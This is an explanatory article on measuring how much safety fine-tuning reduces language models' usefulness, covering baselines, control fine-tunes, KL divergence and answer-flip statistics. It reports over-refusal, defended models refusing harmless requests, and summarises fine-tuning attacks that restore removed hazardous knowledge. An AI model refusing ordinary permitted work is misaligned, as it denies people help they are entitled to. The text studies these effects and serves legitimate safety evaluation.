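# Measuring the Utility Cost of Safety Fine-Tuning: Undefended Baselines, Accuracy, Log-Likelihood and KL Divergence

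## What does a safety fine-tune change, and what counts as a cost?

A safety fine-tune, or "defence", is further training meant to make a language model refuse or resist harmful use. The same training can make the model less useful to people who mean no harm, and that loss is the defence's utility cost. Measuring it means comparing the undefended model, which is the exact saved copy that went into the training, with the defended model that came out. The undefended model lacks only this particular defence. It may already be fairly well behaved, because researchers often start with a chat model whose maker has trained it to follow instructions and refuse many requests.

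A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To produce a reply, software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the replies in the training data more probable. Because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, fine-tuning can also affect prompts unlike those in the training data. For example, an update meant to change the response to a question about nerve gas can shift the probabilities after a question about soup.

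In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) measured how many tokens such shifts affect. They had a chat model write its most probable answer to each of 1,000 requests, then checked how the raw pretrained model ranked each token given the same preceding text. For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, 77.7% of the tokens were also the raw model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its first three. Across three pairs of models, only 5–7% of tokens fell outside the first three. These were mostly stylistic or cautionary words ("However", "Thank", "sorry", "cannot"), and the models differed most near the start of a reply. *The Imitation Game* (2026), which trained models for reasoning and mathematics, reports nearly the same figures for supervised fine-tuning: 78.9% of positions unshifted and 5.5% shifted.

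Neither count isolates the effect of a safety fine-tune. Lin and colleagues measured the full change from raw text predictor to assistant, and a defence added to a finished chat model probably changes fewer tokens. They read their result as support for the view that this kind of training is "superficial", meaning that it adds style to knowledge the model already had. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, concludes more cautiously that the evidence fits this view in selected models but does not establish that such training affects only style. The cautious reading is safer when measuring costs, because the first-choice token can stay the same while its probability falls, and changing even one token in twenty can reverse the meaning of a medical answer if that token is "not".

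Defences differ in what they train on. In refusal training, the developer fine-tunes the model on harmful queries paired with refusals (Xue, Qi and colleagues, *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, 2026). *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists variants that train on pairs of safe and unsafe replies, or use reinforcement learning to reward replies that a judge finds safe. Adversarial training adds jailbreaks, which are prompts disguised to get round a refusal. Unlearning tries to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) discusses both. In the unlearning method from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), one part of the training objective pushes the model's internal activations on biosecurity and hacking texts towards those of a novice, while another keeps its activations on Wikipedia text close to where they were. The side effects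 probably differ too, since refusal training could make the model refuse harmless requests, while unlearning could damage related knowledge.

### Four kinds of cost

A cost of safety fine-tuning is a loss of usefulness on legitimate requests. If a defended model no longer explains how to culture a pathogen for release, the training has had its intended effect. *SAVeR²* (2026), a paper on models that reason step by step before they answer, gives a workable definition of the "safety tax" as any drop in a model's reasoning score after safety training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines the tax as safety training that "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance, which assumes a loss that should be measured. *EvalSafetyGap* points out that the studies usually cited for such a tax measure distinct aspects of the trade-off,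 and argues for measuring safety and usefulness together without assuming a loss. The *SAVeR²* definition is the better starting point, but it covers only reasoning, and a model can become less useful in at least four ways. The first example of each below is invented.

Lost skill or knowledge is the cost people usually have in mind. For example, if a nurse asks for the dose for a 20 kg child at 15 mg per kilogram, the undefended model might correctly answer 300 mg and the defended model 30 mg. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) found losses of this type after a plain safety fine-tune, the largest being 6.3 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Whether a loss shows up depends a good deal on which skills are tested. In *CapTrack* (2026), Thede, Winzeck and colleagues fine-tuned an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on legal data. Its score rose by 0.4% on a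 broad knowledge test and by 0.7% on an instruction-following test, but its multilingual robustness fell by 16.4%. This fine-tune was not a defence, but testing a defence only in English could miss a similar loss.

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request. For example, a homeowner asks how to poison the ivy that is pulling down a wall, and the defended model replies that it cannot help with poisoning. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which sounds violent but asks how to stop a stuck program. Xue and colleagues attribute over-refusal to what they call refusal triggers. The harmful queries in the training data contain both harmful cues and ordinary ones, such as a turn of phrase, and the model learns to refuse in response to either.

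An accuracy test can almost completely miss a rise in false refusals. *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too* (Mai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 8B with and without a published safety fine-tune. Accuracy on 570 knowledge questions fell from 0.66 to 0.62, a drop many people would accept. The rate of false refusals on 500 innocent-looking prompts rose from 0.19 to 0.95. Half of those prompts are labelled "controversial" rather than "harmless", and the scoring counted a reply as a refusal even if it apologised and then helped, so some of these refusals are debatable. But even if the fine-tuned model refused every controversial prompt, the total implies that it also refused about nine in ten of the harmless ones.

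An answer can also get worse, or merely longer, without becoming wrong. Suppose someone asks at what temperature water boils at 2,000 metres. The undefended model says about 93 °C, and the defended model gives the same figure after two paragraphs on the dangers of hot liquids. A test that checks only the figure gives both replies full marks. Ma and colleagues looked for this loss of quality with MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that a judge scores out of ten. Simple fine-tuning on safe dialogues lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 6.20 to 5.67.

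Broken format matters most where a program reads the reply. For example, if a shop's software requests an order as a JSON object (a standard machine-readable layout) and the defended model adds a sentence of safety advice after the closing bracket, the software rejects the whole reply. A safety fine-tune can also improve format, which can raise measured accuracy without making the model more skilled. Mai and colleagues saw the accuracy of one Mistral model rise from 0.18 to 0.50 after a safety fine-tune. When they read the raw replies, they found that the gain came from the model putting its answers in the layout the questions required. Their scoring counted any other layout as wrong.

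Researchers classify these costs in different ways. Mai and colleagues separate utility (whether the model can do the task) from usability (whether it misreads what the user wants). Thede and colleagues sort capabilities into what a model can do when prompted ideally, what it will do by default, and how it carries out instructions. Lost skill falls under the first, over-refusal and long-windedness under the second, and broken format under the third. Reporting the costs separately is useful because one can worsen while others improve, and a single "utility" figure would leave some of them out. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on safe dialogues, its average over six general benchmarks rose from 65.0 to 65.9 and its conversation score rose from 6.08 to 7.53. But over-refusal also rose, from 7.2% to 17.6% on one test and from 15.6% to 40.9% on another.

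### Four instruments

Accuracy is the share of test questions that a model answers correctly. It is easy to understand, but each question counts only as right or wrong, so the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer can fall a lot without changing the score.

Log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability a model assigns to a given text, such as the correct answer to a question. It falls when the model becomes less confident in that answer, even if the model still chooses it. However, it is computed on supplied text rather than on what the model would have written itself.

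KL divergence measures how much two models' next-token probabilities differ at the same point in a text. It averages the logarithm of the ratio of the first model's probability to the second's over all possible tokens, weighted by the first model's probabilities. It is zero only when the two models' probabilities are identical, and it is usually measured in nats, the unit that comes from using natural logarithms.

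Sampled responses are replies that each model generates itself, which people or another model then compare. They show refusals, padding and broken formats directly, but the results are somewhat random and depend on the judge's preferences.

### Getting worse and merely moving

These instruments measure either capability or distance, a distinction taken from *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024). A capability metric scores how well a model does a task, so comparing two models' scores shows whether one does it worse. A distance metric measures how much two models' behaviour differs, regardless of which is better. The paper classes accuracy and perplexity (computed from log-likelihood) as capability metrics, and KL divergence and the share of answers that change between right and wrong as distance metrics. Sampled responses can be used for either purpose, depending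 on whether the judge is asked which reply is better or only whether they differ.

Dutta and colleagues studied compressed models, which engineers make by storing the weights less precisely or deleting some of them. In their main comparison, accuracy changed by at most 2%, while up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. They argue that distance metrics suit compression because a compressed model is supposed to behave exactly like the original. This argument applies only partly to safety fine-tuning, because a defended model is supposed to differ from the undefended one on harmful requests. On ordinary requests the two should ideally behave the same, so distance is worth measuring there, although it is not itself a loss of utility.

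Suppose a defence's training data begins every harmless reply with "Here is" where the undefended model would have begun with "Sure". After training, the two models differ almost totally on the first word of nearly every reply, so the KL divergence at that position is very large, but users have lost nothing. A control fine-tune, which uses the same amount of data with no safety content, might well have moved the model as far. Real cases are seldom this clear. Ma and colleagues trained a defence in which the model writes a short assessment of the user's intent, and a decision, before each reply. Its output differs sharply from the original model's from the first token onward. With one form of this training, Llama 3.1 8B's over-refusal on one test doubled, from 10.0% to 20.4%, even though its average on the six general benchmarks went from 66.3 to 66.8. The benchmarks used a plain text-completion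 format in which the new behaviour never switches on, and Ma and colleagues note that scores taken this way are largely insensitive to safety training.

There is still good reason to treat distance as a warning of loss. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the KL divergence between a fine-tuned model and its starting point, measured on the new task, reliably predicts how much the model forgets elsewhere. In its cleanest experiment, a small network learned to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothes, then was trained further on the digits alone. How much it forgot about the clothes followed the same curve against KL divergence for every training method tested.

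*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested for the same relation in two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. On one training set, divergence correlated moderately with forgetting. On a biomedical training set, it correlated negatively with the loss of instruction-following. Each correlation rested on six data points, too few to refute the earlier finding, and neither study trained a defence. Still, the mixed results make it unsafe to treat KL divergence as a measure of lost capability.

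A small average divergence can also accompany a large loss of utility for some users. Suppose a defended model matches the undefended one exactly except on one request in 200, and those requests all concern drug interactions, which it now refuses to discuss. The divergence averaged over all requests is then 1/200 of the average over the requests that changed, even though the model has become useless to a pharmacist who needs to ask about drug interactions.

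*The WMDP Benchmark* contains a real case of the same arithmetic, with an average score rather than a distance as the reassuring number. Unlearning reduced the chat model Zephyr-7B to nearly random guessing on hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions, as intended. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that spans 57 subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Accuracy held up in college biology and college computer science but fell steeply in virology and computer security, because the training had removed introductory knowledge of those subjects. If two of the 57 subjects each lose 28 points, an average that weights subjects equally falls by only about one point. *SoSBench* (2025) also found that unlearning hazardous science lowered accuracy on science-heavy tests.

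*TMS* (2026) proves that, for any score between 0 and 1, the change in a model's average score on a set of prompts cannot exceed a quantity computed from the KL divergence on those prompts. So if the divergence on drug-interaction questions is very small, the model cannot have become much worse at them. The theorem uses the divergence of whole responses, which accumulates over every token, so a tiny figure per token may add up to a large one over a page of text. Even when the divergence for the whole response is just 0.02 nats, the stated bound allows the score to fall by 20 percentage points. The theorem also doesn't cover prompts outside the test set, and a general-purpose test set may well omit the pharmacist's questions.

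## Which model should the defended model be compared with?

Suppose a defended model scores 62% on a test. The defence lowered the score by 5 points if the undefended model scored 67%, but raised it by 2 points if the undefended model scored 60%. We therefore need the undefended model's score to measure the effect of the defence.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, a defence for models whose weights anyone can download. TAR simulates attempts to fine-tune a model's safeguards away and trains the model to withstand them. When the researchers used it to protect the refusals of Llama 3 8B Instruct, the model's MT-Bench conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3. The paper concludes that the model's abilities are "largely preserved", because 6.3 is still higher than the scores of some fairly capable open models. But anyone who can run the defended model can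 also run the undefended one, so its score should be compared with the undefended model's 8.1.

The paper also describes TAR's score of 6.3 as "comparable" with those of other defences. Two of those defences, which scored 6.0 and 6.2, started from Zephyr-7B and Llama 2 7B. The comparison omits these models' undefended scores, so the defences could have lowered them a lot or not at all. Representation rerouting, another of the defences, started from the same Llama 3 model as TAR and scored 8.0, a drop of 0.1 points compared with TAR's 1.8.

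### Finding the right checkpoint

The baseline should be the checkpoint directly before the defence, because any other model differs from the defended one in more ways than the defence. *TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) presents a framework for comparing defences with undefended baselines. It fine-tunes each model on hazardous biology for 500 steps, tests it before the attack and every 100 steps during it, and combines safety and capability into one score for the whole attack. Putting an undefended model through the same procedure is good design, but the undefended model is Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the three defended models derive from Llama 3 8B Instruct, an earlier release. Differences in their scores could therefore come partly from the change of release.

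One of the defended models scored higher than this baseline, 0.321 to 0.316. The gap could come from the defence or from the difference between the two releases. It is also smaller than the 0.022 change in the baseline's score when Dahlgren and Muhamed changed the batch size of the attack. The capability score at step 0, before the attack has changed the model, is more useful for measuring utility cost.

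Going back too far in a model's history causes a larger error. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, tested SafeLoRA, which edits the weight changes from an ordinary fine-tune so that the model stays safe. It involves no further training, so it isn't a safety fine-tune in the strict sense, but the choice of baseline works the same way. On a set of science questions, the Llama 3.1 8B chat model scored 48.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning on similar questions raised this to 74.1%, and the safest SafeLoRA version scored 67.7%. Against the chat model, SafeLoRA appears to bring a gain of about 20 points. But SafeLoRA starts from a fine-tuned model, and against that it lost about 6. (The researchers picked the best checkpoint for each method separately, so the two may not be exact parent and child.)

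A defence with several stages has more than one possible baseline. TAR, for example, first adds an ordinary safeguard to Llama 3 8B Instruct, then trains the model to keep that safeguard when attacked. Comparing the final model with Llama 3 8B Instruct measures the utility lost over the whole procedure. Comparing it with the model that has only the ordinary safeguard measures the utility lost by making that safeguard tamper-resistant.

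Sometimes no existing checkpoint is a suitable baseline. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) taught the pretrained Llama 2 7B to follow instructions with 52,000 dialogues and mixed safety examples into the same training data. The model could not follow instructions at all before this training, so comparing against it would attribute to the safety data everything the model learned from the dialogues. They therefore trained another copy on the dialogues alone. A company that mixes safety data into its general training would also have to train a separate model without that data to get an undefended baseline.

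### Measuring it again

Researchers should run the undefended model themselves, even if its developer has published a score. Suppose the model card, the developer's description of a released model, gives 67% on the test from the opening example. The developer put five worked examples in each prompt and accepted answers in any layout. A research group gives no worked examples and accepts only a single letter. It measures 62% for its defended model and reports a loss of 5 points. But the undefended model would have scored 60% in the group's set-up, so the group should have reported a gain of 2 points. If the published score is instead lower than the one the group would have measured, the comparison can hide a real loss.

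Small differences in procedure can change a baseline. The TAR paper gives two scores for the undefended Llama 3 8B Instruct on MMLU, the 57-subject knowledge test: 67.3% in its biosecurity experiment and 68.2% in its chemical and cyber experiments. The scores differ because each experiment leaves out the subjects closest to the knowledge it is meant to remove. Using the baseline from the wrong experiment would misstate the defence's effect on accuracy by 0.9 percentage points.

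The defended and undefended models need the same questions, prompts and chat template (the markup that separates the user's words from the model's). They also need the same decoding settings, which control how the software picks each token, and the same answer parser, the script that extracts the final answer from a reply. If the defence comes with a special system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), it helps to run the undefended model with that prompt too, so that the comparison doesn't mix the effect of the prompt with the effect of the training.

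The same parser can still miss more of one model's answers than another's. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested the TAR model that TAR's developers had released on 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. The undefended model scored about 45% and the TAR model 18%. The undefended model always gave a letter, but 22% of the TAR model's replies gave only the text of an option, which the parser could not match to an answer.

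Hossain and colleagues then had a language model grade the TAR model's replies by their meaning, and the score rose to 24%. So roughly 6 of the 27 lost points came from broken format and 21 from wrong answers. (Elsewhere they put the format effect at 8 points.) They note that this agrees with the TAR paper's own biosecurity result, where MMLU accuracy fell from 67.3% to 54.7%. Reporting both scores is better than choosing one, since broken format also makes the model less useful.

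A score below chance often indicates a parsing problem. In TAMPERTEST, the TAR model's average capability over the attack was 0.144 on multiple-choice tests where guessing should give around 0.25. Unreadable answers probably explain part of the shortfall. The undefended model can have the same problem. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' tests, the Llama 3.2 1B chat model scored 19.3% on school science questions that mostly have four options, and fine-tuning raised its score to 68.6%. Some of that gain probably came from learning to reply with a single letter.

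It also matters when utility is measured. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) presents T-Vaccine, a defence meant to keep a model safe when a customer later fine-tunes it on data that includes harmful examples. The paper measures utility only after that fine-tuning, as accuracy on the customer's task. For Llama 2 7B, where the task was to judge the sentiment of short texts, accuracy averaged 92.0% with T-Vaccine and 93.2% without any safety training. The difference is small, but the customer's fine-tuning made 20 passes over examples of the same task, which could have repaired much of any damage done by T-Vaccine.

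Hossain and colleagues tested T-Vaccine on Llama 3 8B models before any such repair, using the method's default settings. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from about 40% to 8%. Most replies copied a worked example from the prompt, stopped before giving an answer or got the answer wrong. Without worked examples, the model scored 7% and refused many harmless questions. *Targeted Vaccine* had not tested the method on Llama 3, so the default settings may suit that model badly. Even so, the paper's utility measure could easily have missed such a collapse.

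A baseline can be measured properly and still be reported incorrectly. *Targeted Vaccine* also compares the defences on three tasks, where the model without safety training scored 93.6%, 88.4% and 18.8%. The average of these scores is 66.9%, but the paper prints 50.2%, which is their sum divided by four. The paper's average for T-Vaccine, 64.4%, is correct. The printed averages therefore make T-Vaccine appear to gain 14 points over the baseline, when it actually loses 2.5 points.

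### Separating the safety content from the fine-tuning

Comparing the defended model with the undefended one measures the total loss of utility but doesn't show what caused it. Fine-tuning can damage a model even if the data has nothing to do with safety. Hsiung and colleagues took their model without safety data and fine-tuned it on Alpaca, a widely used set of general instructions and answers. Its MT-Bench score fell from 6.93 to 5.75. If Alpaca had been a safety dataset, people would probably have blamed the safety content for the drop.

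A developer can use a control fine-tune to estimate how much of the utility loss any fine-tuning would have caused. The control starts from the same undefended model as the defence and uses the same amount of data, number of steps and settings, but leaves out the safety content. For refusal training, the developer can replace each harmful query and its refusal with a harmless query and an ordinary answer. Ideally, the undefended model writes these answers. If a stronger model writes them, the control may learn new skills, and the defence will look worse by comparison. Refusals also tend to be short, so the developer should match the total length of the training text as well as the number of examples.

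The scores in this table are invented:

| Model | Test score | Change from undefended |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 67% | – |
| Control fine-tune | 65% | −2 points |
| Defended | 64% | −3 points |

Here only 1 of the 3 lost points comes from the safety content. Any fine-tune of this size would probably have lost the other 2. Users of the defended model still get a model that scores 3 points lower, so the utility cost is 3 points. The control helps in deciding what to fix. A lower learning rate or some ordinary data in the mix might recover the 2 points, but recovering the remaining point probably means changing the safety data.

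A control can also reveal a drop caused by the safety content when the total change is zero. If the control had scored 70% and the defended model 67%, the same as the undefended model, the safety content would still have lowered the score by 3 points, cancelling the improvement that the same amount of ordinary training would have brought.

Hossain and colleagues ran a control of this kind after testing CTRL, a defence that rewrites training data to make it more predictable to the model. After CTRL training, the MMLU-Pro accuracy of the Llama 3 8B models fell from about 40% to 8%, and the defended chat model kept repeating an answer from one of the worked examples in the prompt. The researchers then fine-tuned the chat model on the same mixture of data without the rewriting, and it behaved the same way. When they removed the worked examples from the prompt, the CTRL model scored 8% and the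 control 3%. The rewriting therefore didn't cause the drop, and they suggest that the training settings or data sources may need changing. However, the mixture included BeaverTails, a safety dataset, so this control can't show whether the safety data caused some of the drop.

### Luck and settings

The 1-point difference in the invented table might also be luck. A training seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples, so two runs that differ only in their seed produce slightly different models. Suppose three runs of the control score 64%, 65% and 66%, and three runs of the defence score 63%, 64% and 65%. The averages still differ by 1 point, but the scores overlap too much to tell from six runs whether the safety content lowered accuracy. Paired statistics, which compare two models question by question, reduce the effect of luck in the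 choice of questions, but they can't show how another training run would have turned out.

Hsiung and colleagues' results show why this matters. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 6.93 on MT-Bench without safety data, 7.03 with 1,000 randomly chosen safety examples, 7.28 with 5,000, and 6.68 with the full set of about 7,700. The share of harmful replies to a set of unsafe prompts fell from 63% without safety data to 22%, 7% and 3%, respectively. Taken at face value, these results mean that 5,000 safety examples made the model both safer and more useful.

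The rise to 7.28 is probably too small to support that interpretation. Hsiung and colleagues also selected 5,000 safety examples in two other ways, based on their similarity to later training tasks, and those models averaged 7.01 and 7.11. Scores therefore differed by up to 0.27 between selection methods, which is most of the apparent gain of 0.35. The 13-billion-parameter model showed the opposite pattern, scoring 7.48 with no safety data, 7.34 with 5,000 random examples and 7.59 with the full set. The results have no error bars, and the models with safety data also trained on more examples in total. The scores show no consistent loss of conversational quality, but they are weak evidence that safety data improves it.

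Very large losses are harder to attribute to chance. The TAR paper repeated its attacks with several seeds, which does not measure how much the defence itself would vary between training runs. But it trained separate models to withhold knowledge of biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and these lost 12.6, 11.7 and 7.5 points on MMLU. Chance is unlikely to explain losses that large in all three training runs.

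Training settings can matter more than the choice of method. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned each of their models on each dataset with four combinations of settings, and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes over the data. On school mathematics problems, the best ordinary fine-tune of Llama 3.1 8B scored 68.5%. The most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint scored 67.8%, and the safest scored 49.7%. SafeLoRA therefore lowered accuracy by either 0.7 or 18.8 points, depending on which checkpoint the researchers chose. The two checkpoints differed much less in safety, with harmful replies to 3.2% of unsafe prompts for the more accurate one and 2.5% for the safer one.

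Safety also changed during training. In most of the models tested, it got worse in the first one or two passes through the training data and then recovered, so stopping early could make the same fine-tune look more dangerous. A control is informative only if it uses the same settings and the same rule for choosing a checkpoint as the defence. That rule should not select the checkpoint with the best score on the test questions, because the best of 20 checkpoints benefits from luck, while the undefended model is scored only once.

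### Comparing rival defences

A developer choosing between defences needs to know how much each one reduces utility for the same amount of safety. Weak defences usually reduce utility very little, so comparing utility alone favours them. The biosecurity results in the TAR paper show how to compare utility at the same level of safety, and how that comparison can fail. All the models start from Llama 3 8B Instruct. RMU is the unlearning method from *The WMDP Benchmark*, LLMU is another unlearning method, and Max Entropy trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about hazardous text. The figures are accuracy in per cent, and guessing would give 25.

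| Model | General knowledge | Hazardous biology | Hazardous biology after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| LLMU | 65.5 | 29.9 | 61.3 |
| Max Entropy | 65.0 | 33.2 | 65.8 |
| TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

Before any attack, the four defended models are about equally safe, and all score close to guessing on hazardous knowledge. TAR is very inefficient at that level of safety, since it loses 12.6 points of general knowledge and the others lose between 1.5 and 2.3. A company that keeps its weights private and does not let customers fine-tune the model would have little reason to choose it. If the developer publishes the weights, the last column matters more. Fine-tuning attacks restored most of the hazardous knowledge in the other three models but little of it in TAR's. None of the three is as safe as TAR after an attack, so they can't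 be compared with it at equal safety, and the developer has to decide whether the extra protection is worth losing about 11 more points of general knowledge.

Hossain and colleagues' results make that trade look less attractive, at least for refusals. They scored attacked models' compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 1. TAR lowered the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76, but the model lost most of its MMLU-Pro accuracy. Their test measured willingness to help rather than knowledge of biology, so these results do not contradict the table.

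Testing each defence at several strengths removes the need for an exact match. The developer varies the amount of safety data, or the weight that training gives to safety, and plots utility against safety for each version. One defence is more efficient than another if its curve shows higher utility at the level of safety the developer needs.

The curve also shows where extra strength stops helping. T-Vaccine disturbs the activations in a chosen number of the model's layers during training. When *Targeted Vaccine* raised that number from 5 to 8, harmful replies fell from 20.4% to 15.0% and accuracy did not fall. Going from 10 layers to 17 left harmful replies at 14.2%, while accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.2%. These accuracies were measured after the customer's fine-tuning, so the full loss of utility may be larger, but on this measure there is no reason to disturb more than about 10 layers.

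Researchers should also tune rival defences as carefully as their own. A group that spends months on its own defence and runs the others with default settings will probably overstate how much the others reduce capability. Hossain and colleagues searched for better settings for two defences on three models each, aiming only to improve safety. In five of the six cases, the loss of capability also shrank. For example, the loss on MMLU-Pro from applying the Booster defence to Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 14 points to 8.

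### If only one comparison is affordable

The full set of comparisons can cost more than the defence itself. Testing five defence strengths with three seeds each, and a control for every run, takes 30 training runs, not counting any rival defence. Few groups could pay for that with a large model, but the expense is less of a problem with small ones. Vishnubhotla and colleagues ran about 80 fine-tunes on a single rented GPU using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

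The comparisons also differ a lot in how much compute they need. The undefended baseline usually needs no training, only a second run of the tests. One control fine-tune takes about as much compute as the defence, or much less if the defence is a method like TAR, where each of the 750 training steps in the biosecurity experiment includes simulated attacks of 64 steps. Using several seeds and a range of strengths multiplies the total. A developer could run these comparisons on a smaller model from the same family, but Hsiung and colleagues' results disagreed between two model sizes, which suggests caution about assuming that small differences will hold in the larger model.

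If researchers can make only one comparison, it should be with the undefended baseline, measured in the same set-up as the defended model. When the safety data is part of general training, this requires one extra run to produce an undefended model. A researcher who designs safety data might prefer the control because it isolates the part they can change, but the control can suffer the same damage as the defended model, and comparing the two would then hide that damage. Compared only with its control, CTRL would look like a 5-point improvement, even though it left the model worse than guessing.

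## What can a difference in accuracy show?

Suppose a developer tests the undefended and defended models on the same 1,000 questions. The undefended model gets 700 right and the defended model 690. This drop of one percentage point could be due to chance. Even if the defence caused it, the two totals don't show whether the model has forgotten something or started refusing harmless questions.

### Choosing tests that can show a loss

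A test is most useful when the undefended model scores somewhere in the middle. If the model gets 98% right, most of the questions are so easy for it that a slightly weaker model would also get them right, and the score would barely change. A model that is only guessing would also score about the same if it became weaker. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) left a mathematics test out of its comparison of 70-billion-parameter models because even the original model scored close to zero, as the software was failing to read its answers.

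Results from compressed models fit this advice. When Dutta and colleagues compressed five chat models to 4 bits with one method, between 5.7% and 10.9% of answers on MMLU switched between right and wrong. On PIQA, an easier test of everyday physical common sense, 3.8% to 6.7% switched.

A middling score doesn't guarantee that a test is sensitive, so it helps to try the test on a model known to be worse. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method that used "known positive controls" of this kind. For a defence, a 4-bit copy of the undefended model would be a control that is easy to make. In Kübler and colleagues' experiments, 4-bit compression lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by 1.7 points over about 25,000 questions. If a test of similar size shows no loss in such a copy, it probably wouldn't show a small loss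 from a defence either.

The tests should cover subjects both close to and far from what the defence restricts, since unlearning in *The WMDP Benchmark* most damaged closely related subjects. For a defence against biological weapons or hacking, suitable questions might ask how a vaccine produces immunity or how an administrator should store passwords. General tests contain few such questions. One MMLU subject in the data from *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) has 198 questions, which is enough to reveal a 28-point drop, but a 2-point loss would be hard to distinguish from chance. A developer who cares about small losses near the restricted subject will probably have to write more questions.

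Tests with long generated answers belong in the set as well as multiple choice. Many multiple-choice tests only compare the probabilities that the model gives to the options, so the model cannot refuse or add a warning. In a long answer, an early change of wording can also alter everything that follows, including the result. In Dutta and colleagues' tests, the chat version of Llama 2 70B changed between right and wrong on 5.7% of MMLU questions after 4-bit compression. On GSM8K, where the model has to write out several steps of school mathematics, the figure was 18.3%, although its accuracy rose by 0.9 points.

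### Equal scores, different answers

An answer flip is a question whose result changes between right and wrong. It is a drop if the undefended model was right and a gain if it was wrong. A change from one wrong answer to another doesn't count. Dutta and colleagues, who introduced the measure, applied six compression schemes to Llama 2 and Yi chat models with 6 to 70 billion parameters and compared each compressed model with its original on seven tests. Counting changes between wrong answers on the multiple-choice tests would have raised the flip figures by another 20–40%.

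In one typical case, a 4-bit version of Llama 2 13B lost only 0.14 points of accuracy on MMLU, but 6.5% of its answers flipped. About 3.3% of the answers went from right to wrong and about 3.2% from wrong to right. The 13.6% mentioned earlier is a less clean example because that model's accuracy also fell by 2.4 points.

Drops and gains nearly cancel, even though a right answer on a four-option question can become wrong in three ways and a wrong answer can become right in only one. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the gap between the probabilities of the model's first and second choices. For the Llama 2 70B chat model on MMLU, this gap averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. A small disturbance is more likely to change the answer when the gap is small, so 4-bit compression changed 13.2% of the wrong answers and only 5.0% of the right ones. About half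 of the changed wrong answers became correct, because a model's second choice is often a good one.

Singh found the same pattern in a much larger collection of public results, with 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The median comparison had 12% flips, while the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points. In 145 comparisons the two models had identical accuracy, but 128 of those contained flips. The most extreme of these was the 198-question subject mentioned above, which had 34 drops and 34 gains.

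But some flips occur even when the model is unchanged. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct twice with the same command, always taking the most probable token, and 1.3% of the answers flipped. Rounding errors in the hardware are enough to cause this. Different software or a different type of chip raised the figure to between 2.4% and 2.8%. Flips caused by compression or a defence need to be compared with these noise floors.

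Kübler and colleagues also object to treating flips as damage. Two of their compressed models had almost the same flip rate, 8.7% and 9.0%, but the first was no less accurate than the original, while the second had lost 0.8 points of accuracy. The difference came from the balance of drops and gains.

A defence may not produce the same balance of gained and lost correct answers as compression, which disturbs a model more or less at random. Safety training pushes the model in a particular direction. A new refusal can turn a right answer into a failure but can't do the reverse. If losses greatly outnumber gains, the developer has reason to suspect a systematic effect rather than noise.

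### Is the one-point drop real?

Suppose that the developer in the opening example kept the result for every question:

| | Defended right | Defended not right |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended right | 660 | 40 |
| Undefended not right | 30 | 270 |

There are 40 drops and 30 gains, so 7% of the answers flipped. To estimate the precision of the one-point difference, we can score each question −1 for a drop, +1 for a gain and 0 for no change. The scores average −10/1,000, or −1.0 point. Their variance is the flip rate minus the square of the average, which is 0.07 − 0.0001 = 0.0699. Dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0084, or 0.84 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the average, from about −2.6 to +0.6 points.

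This is a paired analysis because it compares the two models question by question. With only the totals, the developer would have had to treat the scores as if they came from two separate sets of questions. The standard error would then be √(0.7 × 0.3/1,000 + 0.69 × 0.31/1,000), or 2.06 points, and the interval would run from about −5 to +3. The paired standard error is smaller because many of the same questions are easy or hard for both models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this reduction in variance "free" and recommends pairing whenever two models answer the same questions.

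McNemar's test uses only the 70 flips. If the defence made no difference to accuracy, each flip would be equally likely to be a drop or a gain. The test statistic is the squared difference between drops and gains, divided by their sum, which gives (40 − 30)²/70 = 1.43. Under the usual approximation, a value at least this large would occur about 23% of the time if there were no true difference (p ≈ 0.23), so the drop in accuracy is not statistically significant.

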